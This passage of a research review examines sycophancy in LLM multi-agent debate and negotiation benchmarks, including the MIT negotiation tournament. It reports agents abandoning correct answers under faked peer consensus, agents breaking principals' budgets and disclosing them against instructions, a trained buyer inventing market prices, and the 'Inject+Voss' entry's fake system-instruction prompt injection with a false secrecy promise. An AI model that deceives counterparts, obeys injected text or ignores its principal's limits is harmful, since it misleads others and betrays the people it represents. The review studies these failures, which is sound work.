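Private revision scored higher than debate in every row, though both Llama differences could be chance, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Qwen's score on GSM-Hard more than doubled with debate, but it rose slightly more with private revision. The Qwen result on MMLU-Hard is also less reliable than it looks, because when the researchers made the model's output more random, private revision fell to 60.0% and debate scored 61.7%.

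Debate sometimes scored lower than private revision even when agents kept most of their right answers. In a debate round on GSM-Hard, Qwen agents corrected 19% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 7% of their right ones. The team still scored lower than it did with private revision, probably because the agents converged too early. After private revision, at least one agent in the team had the right answer to 70% of the questions, compared with 65% after debate. In a preliminary test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debating agents abandoned no right answers, but debate scored 58.6% and private revision 63.0%, because fewer debating teams ever found the right answer. The clear case of agents being talked out of right answers is Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents abandoned 70% of them after reading their peers' responses.

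The paper reports a "modal sycophancy rate" of up to 85.5%, meant to measure how often agents drop their own reasoning to adopt their peers' most common answer. This figure is somewhat suspect because it seems to include agents that kept an answer they already shared. In the same set-up (Qwen on MMLU-Hard), about 87% of agents agreed on the most common answer before any discussion. Agents that read about an unrelated problem also matched that problem's most common answer about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance with four options.

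Bertalanič and Fortuna caught another artefact themselves. With a limit of 350 tokens per reply, Ministral appeared to score 26 points lower on MMLU-Hard in debate than alone. By the last round, 82% of its debating agents' replies had hit the limit before stating a final answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3 points.

### Collapses and corrections

Debate can change individual outcomes in both directions while leaving overall accuracy almost the same. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, sort each debate by whether the majority was right at the start and at the end. In their worked example, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions, and the majority was initially right on 152. After debating, it was wrong on 6 of those and right on 5 of the other 48. The total fell to 151, a drop of half a percentage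 point, although 11 outcomes had changed.

"Collapse" here means that a right majority became a wrong one, which is a much stricter definition than Yao and colleagues'. It happened in 253 of 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro (3.7%). This is compatible with a disagreement collapse rate of 86%, because the stricter measure doesn't treat debates that stayed split as collapses, and its rate is a share of all debates rather than only those that started split.

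In the 6,525 debates between copies of locally run models, skipping the discussion and keeping each group's first majority answer would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Skipping the debate would be better only if a collapse were considered at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

How often a model changes its answer is a poor guide to whether it mostly corrects errors or abandons correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers during debate at nearly the same rate, 71% and 73%, but Sonnet's groups lost 2% of their correct majorities and Llama's lost 8%. Among six Qwen models, the share of correct majorities lost ranged from 5% to 48%.

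Reasoning before answering made groups less likely to lose a correct majority, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. Groups of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b lost 3.1% of their correct majorities at low reasoning effort and 2.2% at medium effort. They corrected 16% of their wrong majorities at low effort and 12% at medium effort.

Li and colleagues seem to contradict *The Cost of Consensus*. Across 12 settings, they found private revision 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than peer debate. Much of the difference comes from ties. Three agents end up without a majority more often when they revise alone than when they debate, and the researchers counted every tie as wrong. When they instead credited each tie with its chance of being right, private revision ranged from 1.6 points worse than debate to 0.4 points better. Bertalanič and Fortuna used larger teams and broke ties by the agents'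 stated confidence, so ties lowered their accuracy less. Together with the result from Hao and colleagues, this suggests that peers add little accuracy beyond what a second attempt provides, and that part of this gain comes from helping the group settle on an answer.

Debate can do worse than a simple vote when one agent starts with bad information. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of groups of three agents, found that debate never did significantly better than voting when one agent was misinformed. On ethics questions it did worse with all three models tested, because the misinformed agent persuaded the other agents, who would have outvoted it. Debate did better only when most of the group was misinformed and would have voted for the wrong answer.

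### Who appears to be speaking

In most of these debates, the agent receives its peers' answers in a message with the same label as a user's. An experiment in *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) suggests that, at least for a small model, an agent does not give a counterpart's words less weight when they arrive as the result of a tool call instead.

One experiment used 400 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly with high confidence. Before answering each question again, the model read arguments for the same wrong answer from three other named models, followed by a line stating that all three agreed. It gave the wrong answer 76% of the time when this text came in a user's message and 98% of the time when it came in a tool's output. With deliberately weak arguments, it did so 30% of the time for user messages and almost 100% of the time for tool outputs. The model had to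 answer immediately with a single letter, so it could not reason about the arguments first. A larger model with time to reason might resist better.

The closing line accounted for much of the effect. Without the names or the line, the same arguments in a user's message produced the wrong answer 36% of the time, and restoring only the line raised this to 81%. Anyone who controls several accounts on a live agent network could easily fake that kind of consensus.

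In the experiment, base models deferred to peers at least as often as their fine-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families. Preference training therefore cannot fully explain deference to peers, just as it cannot fully explain deference to users.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) examines how models respond to pressure from users. Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were genuine. In one condition, a follow-up message said "I think you're wrong", stated the opposite verdict and asked the model to reconsider. Mean accuracy was 54.2% in this condition, compared with 60.4% when the models answered only once. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of the verdicts.

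An agent that revises its work several times for a client is often in this situation, but the pressure imitates a user's, and a model has more reason to listen to its user than to a rival's agent. The paper calls the pressure false, but the message contradicted whatever the model had said, so it was correct whenever the model was wrong. Models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. If their first verdicts were about as accurate as in the single-answer condition, they abandoned roughly a third of their right answers and only about 15% of their wrong ones. However, those changes alone should have lowered accuracy by 13 points, and it fell by only 6. The figures are consistent only if the first verdicts were about 7 points more accurate under this condition than in the baseline.

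### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to make the agents less agreeable. Yao and colleagues wrote system prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree (level 1) to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy (level 8). They tested pairs of debaters on CommonsenseQA in every combination of the eight levels and a ninth option, an agent with no such prompt.

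Pairs of very agreeable agents usually scored lowest. Two Qwen agents scored 81.98% when both were peacemakers and 83.87% in their best setting. The largest gap between the best and worst settings was 5.9 points, for Llama and Qwen on MMLU Pro. Changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

The paper concludes from its best settings that designers should mix peacemakers with troublemakers, so that some agents hold their positions while others can still be persuaded. The evidence for this is thin. When Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, the best score (82.06%) came from two troublemakers. Neither that pair nor the best Qwen pair reached the 85.50% that Qwen scored alone. And when you pick the best of 45 or 81 combinations tried on the same questions, part of its lead will be luck.

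Prompts about tone may also affect agents' wording more than their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, debate 50 opinion questions with no right answer. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet in two-member debates the agents switched options in only 4–5% of turns, and over whole debates more than 90% of final choices matched the first. These models may be less likely to change their answers than the older and smaller ones used for most of the quiz results, or opinions may be easier to maintain than answers to hard questions.

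Other instructions have done no better. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases these switches became more common. Hao and colleagues gave a prompt encouraging independence to the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The same prompt raised accuracy by 15 points when given only to agents known to be right and at high risk of switching, but outside an experiment nobody knows which agents these are. Kumarappan and Mujoo's best defensive prompt cut yielding by 65 points against the kind of pressure it was written for, but by only 14–28 points against other kinds.

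*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that favoring a group's most confident members can make blind conformity worse, because confidence is unreliable. Confidence was also unreliable in the small models in *The Cost of Consensus*. Before any debate, Qwen2.5-7B reported an average confidence of 99 out of 100 when it was right and 98 when it was wrong.

Li and colleagues found that 59% of the collapses they tracked began in the first round of discussion, so they tested a rule that returned the group to its original answer if the majority changed in that round. In 1,255 debates, the rule prevented 74 collapses but lost 56 corrections, a net gain of 1.4 points. All of the benefit came from four models that were especially prone to collapse. For the others, the rule prevented no collapses and lost 7 corrections.

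The largest effect came from having one of the other models argue for the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B then yielded 54–73 points less often, whether the text arrived as a user's message, a tool's output or the model's own earlier words. The researchers therefore recommend building dissent into systems of agents. In their experiment, though, they knew the right answer and assigned the dissenter to defend it. A dissenter that argues against the majority regardless of the facts would help agents keep wrong answers as well as right ones. Hao and colleagues also found that, among agents that were wrong and held firm when asked again, about half had no colleague with the right answer.

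## Bargaining benchmarks without an attacker

Bargaining has no single correct outcome, so judging a concession requires knowing what else the agent could have got. Benchmark designers therefore set both sides' reservation prices themselves. They can then calculate what share of the available gain an agent won for its principal, even though neither agent knows the other's limit.

### Finished tasks, poor deals

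Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) has two tasks. In the calendar task, an agent manages one person's calendar for a day and receives a meeting request from another person's agent. It has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its principal likes each time slot. The other side has exactly the opposite preferences, and its first request always clashes with an existing appointment. At least three slots are free for both. In the marketplace task, the agent buys a product from a seller whose opening price is always above the most the buyer would pay.

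The benchmark's "outcome optimality" is the share of the available value that the agent wins. It is 1 for the principal's best outcome within the zone of possible agreement and 0 for the worst. In the coffee-bean game, a buyer would score 0 at $8 a bean, 0.5 at $6 and 1 at $4.

An agent could score well by luck if the other side's first offer was generous, so the benchmark also measures "due diligence". At each decision, a fixed program works out what a competent advocate would do, such as checking the calendar, opening with the principal's favourite option, and conceding only when better options have run out. The due diligence score is the share of decisions in which the agent did the same.

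The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The counterpart always ran on Gemini 3 Flash and proposed first, and talks lasted at most ten rounds. Nearly every task ended in a meeting or a sale. But in the marketplace, all four models scored at or near zero, meaning their principals paid close to the most they were willing to pay. Calendar scores were higher but still averaged below the midpoint.

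GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three models haggled diligently but still got a poor deal in roughly 90% of tasks. In the calendar task, every model scored at least 0.5 on both measures more than half the time, and Gemini did so 90% of the time. These scores are hard to reconcile with an average outcome below the midpoint, since they imply that Gemini's average outcome was at least 0.45. The two results may come from different prompts.

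One of the prompts told agents to consult every available source and to push for the best outcome for the user. This raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely changed GPT-4.1's scores. Unclear instructions therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

Microsoft Research also ran the tasks with counterparts that tried to manipulate the agent, some with planned tactics and some with odd, improvised ones. In the calendar task, the models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with these counterparts and got substantially worse slots. In the marketplace, agents refused more often, and those that negotiated won about as little as they had without manipulation. Their scores were already near zero and could hardly fall, so this result does not show that they resisted the manipulation.

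### How much depends on the seller

Another Microsoft team, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), adapted the marketplace task in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* and scored it in the same way, but got very different results. The original marketplace scores seem to show that agents give away almost everything, whereas in the adapted version GPT-4.1 won 80% of the available gain and GPT-5.5 won 98.5%. The two versions run on different software, and their sellers probably differ in how readily they concede.

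A buyer can haggle well and still pay its maximum if the seller refuses to lower its price. Running Microsoft's competent-advocate program against the original seller would be one way to check for this. If the program also scored near zero, the agents' low scores would reflect the seller's behavior more than their own.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by replacing the opponent with a program. The program has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and it sets its prices by fixed rules. A language model then puts each decision into words but cannot change it. Each of 13 models negotiated the same 1,800 cases, so differences in their results come from the models, not the opponent.

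When a deal was possible, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini almost always reached one. Of these 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals but won the smallest share of the available gain (52%), while Claude Opus 4.6 won the largest (69%). GPT-4o-mini won 19%, less than the 39% won by a simple script that moved 30% of the way to its limit with each offer.

No strategy could have won everything, since the program's limit was hidden. The 12 models fell 23% to 43% short of the best strategy the researchers could compute. This gap is probably a fairer estimate of how much these models lose in price bargaining than the near-total loss in Microsoft's marketplace.

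### Training a small model to hold out

Hua and colleagues also tried to remove this weakness through training, with a method they call SocialRL. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for each of six tasks, using reinforcement learning and rewarding only the final outcome for the principal. For the two price-haggling tasks, they first trained the model to imitate example negotiations, because it opened with a low offer so rarely that there was little good bargaining to reward.

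| Task | Untrained | Trained for this task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal (dividing items) | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.491 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist (price) | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.540 | 0.746 |
| Job interview (five contract terms) | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.588 | 0.590 |
| Calendar (meeting time) | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.673 | 0.702 |
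| Marketplace (price) | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.708 |

A single model trained on all six tasks in turn averaged 0.627, about the same as GPT-4.1 but well below GPT-5.5.

Opening offers changed the most. In the marketplace, the untrained buyer opened at 96% of the most it would pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that limit or its budget. After training, it opened at 36% of its limit and almost never revealed it. In one Craigslist negotiation, the listing price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model opened at $150, rejected an offer of $250 and bought at $190.

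Calendar training made the model more likely to end a game without a meeting. Before it, 92% of games ended in a meeting and 63% earned the principal nothing, as measured on the copy trained for the marketplace. Afterwards, 74% ended in a meeting and 35% earned nothing. Since games without a meeting also earn nothing, worthless meetings fell from about 55% of games to about 9%.

Hua and colleagues explain the original weakness by distinguishing a good assistant from a good delegate. Developers train assistants to be open, agreeable and keen to reach consensus. A delegate has to keep its principal's secrets and sometimes refuse to agree, so these habits can make it easy to exploit. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that further training can change the behaviour. To show that assistant training caused the weakness, they would have to compare the model with a version from before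 that training.

After training, the model's share of polite messages in CaSiNo rose from 16% to 59%, while the share of games in which it conceded too much fell from 17.3% to 13.6%. This suggests that an agent can be polite without conceding too much.

However, the model did learn to bluff. After imitating the example negotiations, the Craigslist buyer mentioned market prices in 29.6% of its messages, up from 3.7%. The task supplies no market prices, so the model invented some of them. A reward based only on the outcome does not penalize this kind of deception.

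### Broken budgets in older models

Some agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still made deals that their principals had ruled out. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, negotiated the prices of real cars, electronic devices and homes, with buyers' budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.3%, compared with 2.7% for o3 and 2.2% for GPT-4.1. All the violations occurred when the budget was below the retail price.

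All nine models have since been superseded, and this failure has become rare in simple price bargaining. When no acceptable deal was possible in TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal, and the other did so in 0.17% of cases. Better models may not be the only reason, since even GPT-4o-mini never agreed to a bad deal there. The agents also submitted prices in a fixed format, which probably made the limit easier to respect.

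Some of the buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer disclosed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way.

Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest average discounts. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as buyers settling too early. But part of the gap exists because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't buy without a discount.

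### Is it sycophancy?

These results show that agents conceded more than they needed to, but not why. The agents might have been sycophantic, misjudged what the counterpart would accept, treated any deal as success, or aimed for a fair split.

The most direct evidence for sycophancy is how agents respond to tone. The program's messages reveal its mood and stance in some versions of TERMS-Bench, but reveal little in others. The revealing messages contain useful information and do not affect the program's prices, so a good negotiator should do at least as well with them. Yet all 13 models did worse, by 1 to 6 percentage points of the available gain. Zhang and colleagues report that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their behaviour brittle.

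This effect is much smaller than the total shortfall. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6 points when the messages were revealing, but it was about 20 points behind the best computed strategy overall. The effect also shrank for all 11 models that the researchers retested with real Amazon price data, where a reference price gave agents a firmer guide.

SocialRL provides some evidence that poor deals don't all come from a single agreeable disposition. If they did, training it away in one task should help in the others. Training on the marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502, but it lowered the job-interview score from 0.479 to 0.371 and the calendar score slightly. The model seems to have learned to haggle over a price rather than to stand up for its principal in general. Still, it might have learned a narrow routine that left an agreeable disposition in place.

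### Misreading the counterpart

An agent that concedes because it misjudges its counterpart should do better when told what the counterpart wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this at Salesforce in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two agents running on the same model, Qwen3-235B, negotiated over a car and had to settle ten terms, including the price, colour and warranty. In some runs, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

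The informed agents described those priorities accurately in their reasoning but gained little from them. Scores ran from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the ideal deal). When only the seller received the list, the buyer's average rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. With 100 runs per condition, the seller's fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the advantage the list should have given it. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return.

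The researchers then required both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals did not become more efficient.

The sellers' behaviour looks sycophantic, but a general tendency to please should also affect the buyers, which ran on the same model and tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted. The model might instead be imitating its training text, in which salespeople often accommodate customers. The sellers may also have been poor at bargaining, since Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price depended far more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

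Stronger models made better use of information in TERMS-Bench. When Zhang and colleagues told agents the counterpart's exact price limit, urgency and stance, Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the computed strategy, which did not have that information. Grok 4.20 roughly matched the computed strategy, and GPT-4o-mini barely improved. An agent that conceded mainly to please would presumably have kept conceding after learning the limit, so the strongest models' main problem, at least in price bargaining, seems to be deciding how hard to push when unsure of the other side's limit.

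That uncertainty is hard to remove with a better estimate. When the researchers gave agents correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits instead of the traits themselves, Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of its gap to the computed strategy. An agent that knows the exact limit knows what to offer, but probabilities or a list of priorities help only if it can turn them into a plan.

Making such a plan involves predicting how the counterpart will react. In SocialRL, the untrained model identified the counterpart's preferences 62% of the time and predicted its next move about 54% of the time. Trained versions that predicted the next move better also got better deals, while identifying preferences better made little difference. Asking the untrained model to write out the counterpart's preferences and likely next move before acting lowered its average score on four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353.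 Training it on examples that included this reasoning raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for examples without it.

### Finishing the job or splitting the difference

Some agents appear to respect their limit but stop bargaining once an offer falls within it. In Microsoft's earlier simulated market, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that agents treat any agreement as success, because the models in TERMS-Bench almost never accepted a deal worse than no deal. It is also consistent with the smaller discounts that buyers with large budgets won in 2025, and with the improvement when Microsoft told agents to seek the best outcome. A cleaner test would keep the limit fixed and describe the job either as buying the product or as getting the lowest price.

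Agents that follow a fairness norm should reach deals near the midpoint. The human negotiators in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) settled there, at $230,000. The models settled lower. GPT-4.1-nano came closest, at $228,500, and several sellers revealed their minimum price early despite instructions not to. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also found that fairness constrained people's offers, whereas language models made generous proposals that the other side was likely to accept. Agents based on GPT-4o still won about as much as people did, so comparing only final scores would have missed the difference. Fairness also cannot explain the near-zero scores in Microsoft's marketplace.

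Even splits are more common when a better trade is hard to see. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other values A at 1 and B at 2. They earn 400 points in total if each takes the good it prefers, but 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods evenly. When two small Llama models negotiated in free conversation and reached a deal, they averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum.

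The paper attributes such results partly to premature concession, but its measure cannot detect such concessions because the total is 300 points whether one agent hands over everything or the two split evenly. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't test whether sycophancy is the cause.

They also tested a remedy that leaves the models unchanged. Agents send offers in a fixed format designed to work with Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents. A program checks each message before delivery and returns any that break the rules, such as an offer made after the deadline. The format alone raised the two models' agreement rates from 90% and 93% to 100%, although at least two of the smaller model's three apparent failures were agreements that the software had missed. The format also raised the larger model's efficiency from 76% to 84%. Adding the checks made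 outcomes less variable but barely changed the averages.

The program can also flag an offer that is worse for the sender than the sender's previous one. But every ordinary concession fits that description, so the flag can't distinguish sycophantic concessions from ordinary ones.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Transcripts and final prices alone rarely show why an agent conceded. In the trading game *SidConArena* (2026), an agent held a scarce token that several others wanted, yet it accepted the first offer as reasonable. It may have been trying to please the other agent, overlooked the competition, considered the price fair, or been satisfied with any trade. Comparisons between models have the same limitation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models create more value and more reliably avoid contracts worse than no deal. Better arithmetic, better strategy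 or less deference could explain this result.

A benchmark is more informative when it changes one thing and holds the rest of the negotiation constant. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) does this to measure the harm from leaked secrets. The agent's counterpart follows fixed rules, so the researchers can replay a negotiation with and without the sentence that reveals a secret and see how much the leak hurt the agent's result. Some of the benchmark's other tests change only the counterpart's words, for example by adding false urgency, and keep its schedule of price concessions the same.

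The same approach could test for sycophancy by adding a line such as "I'd be so disappointed to lose this" to the buyer's messages while keeping every offer identical. If the agent conceded more with the line than without it, neither poor arithmetic nor a preference for even splits would explain the difference. The agent might still have taken the line as a sign that the buyer was about to leave. Telling it the buyer's true limit in both runs would largely rule that out, because the agent would know the buyer could pay more.

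## The MIT negotiation tournament

In February 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT let the public design agents and had them bargain with one another. Benchmarks mostly test agents against opponents that researchers designed. The tournament's results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

### How the competition worked

Each entrant wrote a prompt, which the organisers' software turned into an agent. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. Entrants then saw their results and revised their prompts, and 197 entered the final. The final had three exercises, which covered a chair sale, a tenancy and a job contract. Each agent played both roles against every other agent, so it negotiated 392 times in each exercise.

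An early version of the paper gave about 120,000 negotiations, while the published version gives more than 180,000. The final had 115,836 negotiations and the preliminary round had 64,262, so the larger figure seems to include both.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that won the smallest share of the available gain in TERMS-Bench. The organisers told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. This made the results depend more on the prompts, but it may have removed some ordinary caution, such as keeping its limit private.

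In the chair sale, the seller could get $40 from a furniture store and the buyer could get a similar chair for $120, so the two sides had $80 to share. The value an agent claimed was the difference between the agreed price and its own alternative, or zero if the talks failed. In the tenancy and the job contract, an agent earned up to 3,500 points for a deal and 500 for no deal. The organisers also scored the two sides' combined points, the number of messages, and the counterpart's satisfaction, based on a standard questionnaire filled in by the counterpart's model.

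The prompt alone made a large difference. In the chair sale, the worst agent averaged $9.80 per negotiation and the best $49.13.

### Warm agents closed more deals

GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. For each exercise, the researchers then fitted the equation

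outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

They used a logistic version to predict whether the agents reached a deal. Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises, but dominance had no detectable effect on the deal rate.

The table shows how much more or less an agent claimed when its prompt scored 50 points higher on one trait and the same on the other. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

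| Negotiation | Warmer: all talks | Warmer: deals only | More dominant: all talks | More dominant: deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | −$1* | +$0.50* |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1* | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points* | +28 points |
| Tenancy | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points* | +10 points* |

The early version of the paper reported that warm agents claimed less value in the deals they reached, whereas the published version emphasizes that they did better overall. Both are true. In the tenancy negotiation, each side got about 2,700 points for a deal and 500 for no deal, so an agent that gave up 90 points in every deal would make up the loss by closing about three more deals per hundred negotiations.

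The finding that dominant agents claimed more value is weaker. It holds clearly in the chair negotiation, but in the job negotiation it holds only when the agents reached a deal. Together, the two traits explained 1% or less of the variation in what agents claimed, so neither predicts much about a single negotiation.

The paper's abstract reports that warmth was associated with better results on all the main measures, but these measures overlap heavily. In the chair sale, the counterpart's satisfaction was almost always close to 5.7 after a deal, and the overall average of 4.96 implies that it was about 3.4 when no deal was reached. Combined points also varied little between deals. An agent that closed more deals would therefore score better on both measures, even if its deals were no better than other agents'.

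Warmth therefore helped largely because so many negotiations were failing. About a third of the chair negotiations ended without a sale, although the buyer and seller had $80 to share in every one. Nearly every task in Microsoft's marketplace benchmark ended in a sale, so a warm prompt there could have added few deals and might only have led to worse prices.

Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, prompts became colder and more dominant on average after the first results came in.

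### Why the cold agents failed

Nobody assigned warmth at random, so cold prompts may have done badly for reasons other than their tone. One entry, called "Loser", scored zero on both traits and consisted of the instruction "Be the worst negotiator possible". A few entries like this would make coldness look harmful even if tone had no effect.

The agent "The Art of the Deal" scored 100 for dominance and zero for warmth, and its prompt called for lies, threats and personal attacks. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away rather than put up with this. But the price is enough to explain the failure in the one exchange that the researchers printed. The buyer offered $125, the seller refused to go below $140, and the buyer left to buy from the store, which charged less than $125.

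Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other side behaves. The tournament did not test this idea.

### Skill or exploitation?

Warmth might be a legitimate skill that helps two parties find a deal they both want, or it might work by exploiting the other model's sycophancy.

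In the deals they closed, warm agents on average got terms that were worse than or about the same as other agents' terms. This suggests that the main effect of warmth was not the simplest form of exploitation, charming the counterpart into a worse price. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because warm agents may have closed deals with tough opponents that would have walked away from anyone else, and those deals would tend to have poor terms. Warm prompts may also have made agents concede more themselves, which could hide any extra concessions from the other side.

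Most of the benefit came from talks that would otherwise have failed. If a seller's friendliness persuades a buyer to stay, and the buyer then pays $90 for the chair, nobody is harmed and the buyer is $30 better off than if it had gone to the store.

The harm would come from deals that were worse than no deal, and some of these occurred. "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It was prompted to build rapport above all else, then use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible. In a printed exchange, it sold the chair and a small cushion for $126 to a buyer that had mentioned the store's $120 price for the chair. The buyer should have refused the deal unless the cushion was worth at least $6.

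Buyers offered more than $120 both to the charming seller and to "The Art of the Deal", which was insulting, so charm may not explain the high offers. GPT-4o-mini may have failed to account for its alternative regardless of the seller's tone. Both exchanges are weak evidence either way, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

The preliminary round suggests that agents repeatedly accepted bad deals. The two sides' gains from a table sale added up to about $100. If every sale had left both sides at least as well off as walking away, each gain would have been between $0 and $100, and the standard deviation of the gains could not have exceeded $50. It was about $63, so some agents must have accepted prices that were worse for them than walking away, unless the software recorded prices wrongly. The regressions do not show whether warm counterparts caused this.

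A separate experiment by Vaccaro tested how people react to warm chatbots. In preliminary results on the Program on Negotiation's page for a 2025 summit, prompting a chatbot to be warm made people more satisfied but got the chatbot worse deals. A chatbot prompted to be both warm and dominant got better deals and left people more satisfied than one without such a prompt.

The tournament's prompts changed tone and offers together, so its averages cannot isolate the effect of tone. A test could do so by varying only the tone and counting how often the counterpart accepted a deal that was worse for it than no deal.

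### Inject+Voss

"Inject+Voss", one of the agents that claimed the most value, relied on tricking its counterpart. It first asked for an offer on every term, then sent a message that, according to MIT Sloan, looked like a system instruction. The agent used this message to ask for the counterpart's first, second, and best and final offers, with a false promise that the sender would not see the answer.

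If the counterpart complied, Inject+Voss accepted the third offer. Otherwise it answered each proposal with "How am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation author Chris Voss, and accepted only an offer that had stayed the same five times in a row. In a chair sale whose transcript is printed in the paper, the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss sold at $120, taking the whole $80 gain.

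The paper's supplement ranks Pungas's entry second for value claimed, but Pungas says in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that it won first place in that category. The two rankings may have covered different exercises. Pungas works for Pactum, which sells negotiation software, and uses the result to argue that ordinary programs should check constraints and do the arithmetic while language models handle the conversation.

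Inject+Voss was in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall rank. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that exploitation damages relationships, as it does among people. A simpler explanation is that satisfaction mostly depended on whether there was a deal. An agent that waits for the same offer five times will probably end many talks without a deal when its trick doesn't work. When the trick did work, the counterpart had its own offer accepted and may never have noticed anything wrong.

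It is also unclear how much the false authority mattered. Pungas could often get close to an agent's limit just by falsely saying he had lost his record of its offers and asking for a reminder, without claiming any authority over the agent. GPT-4o-mini may have revealed its offers mainly because someone asked. Sending the same request with and without the official appearance and the promise of secrecy would show what each contributed.

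Pungas also tried to convince agents that they had already offered him a good price, and to steer them by triggering their safety training, but both attempts failed. He had more success gradually worsening his terms while adding absurd extras, such as bags of chips, until the other agent accepted its minimum. He also noticed that agents tended to stand by any offers they had disclosed.

The tournament software may have made deception easier. According to Pungas, it gave the model every negotiating message as a user message, labeled with the speaker's role. A counterpart's request therefore arrived in the same format as the instructions that models learn to follow. Sending it as tool output might not have helped, since Kumarappan and Mujoo's small Llama model readily deferred to such text.

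The tournament shows that someone who can write a prompt and test it in a practice area could discover this tactic by trial and error, but not how common such tactics are in commerce. Entrants were trying to win a contest of one-off negotiations, with no customers to lose and no contract law to consider. A company that expects to deal with the same supplier next year has more reason to avoid such tactics, while a fraudster has less. Vaccaro and colleagues did not study these tactics systematically, so there is no reliable rate even for the 197 entries.

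### NegoMate

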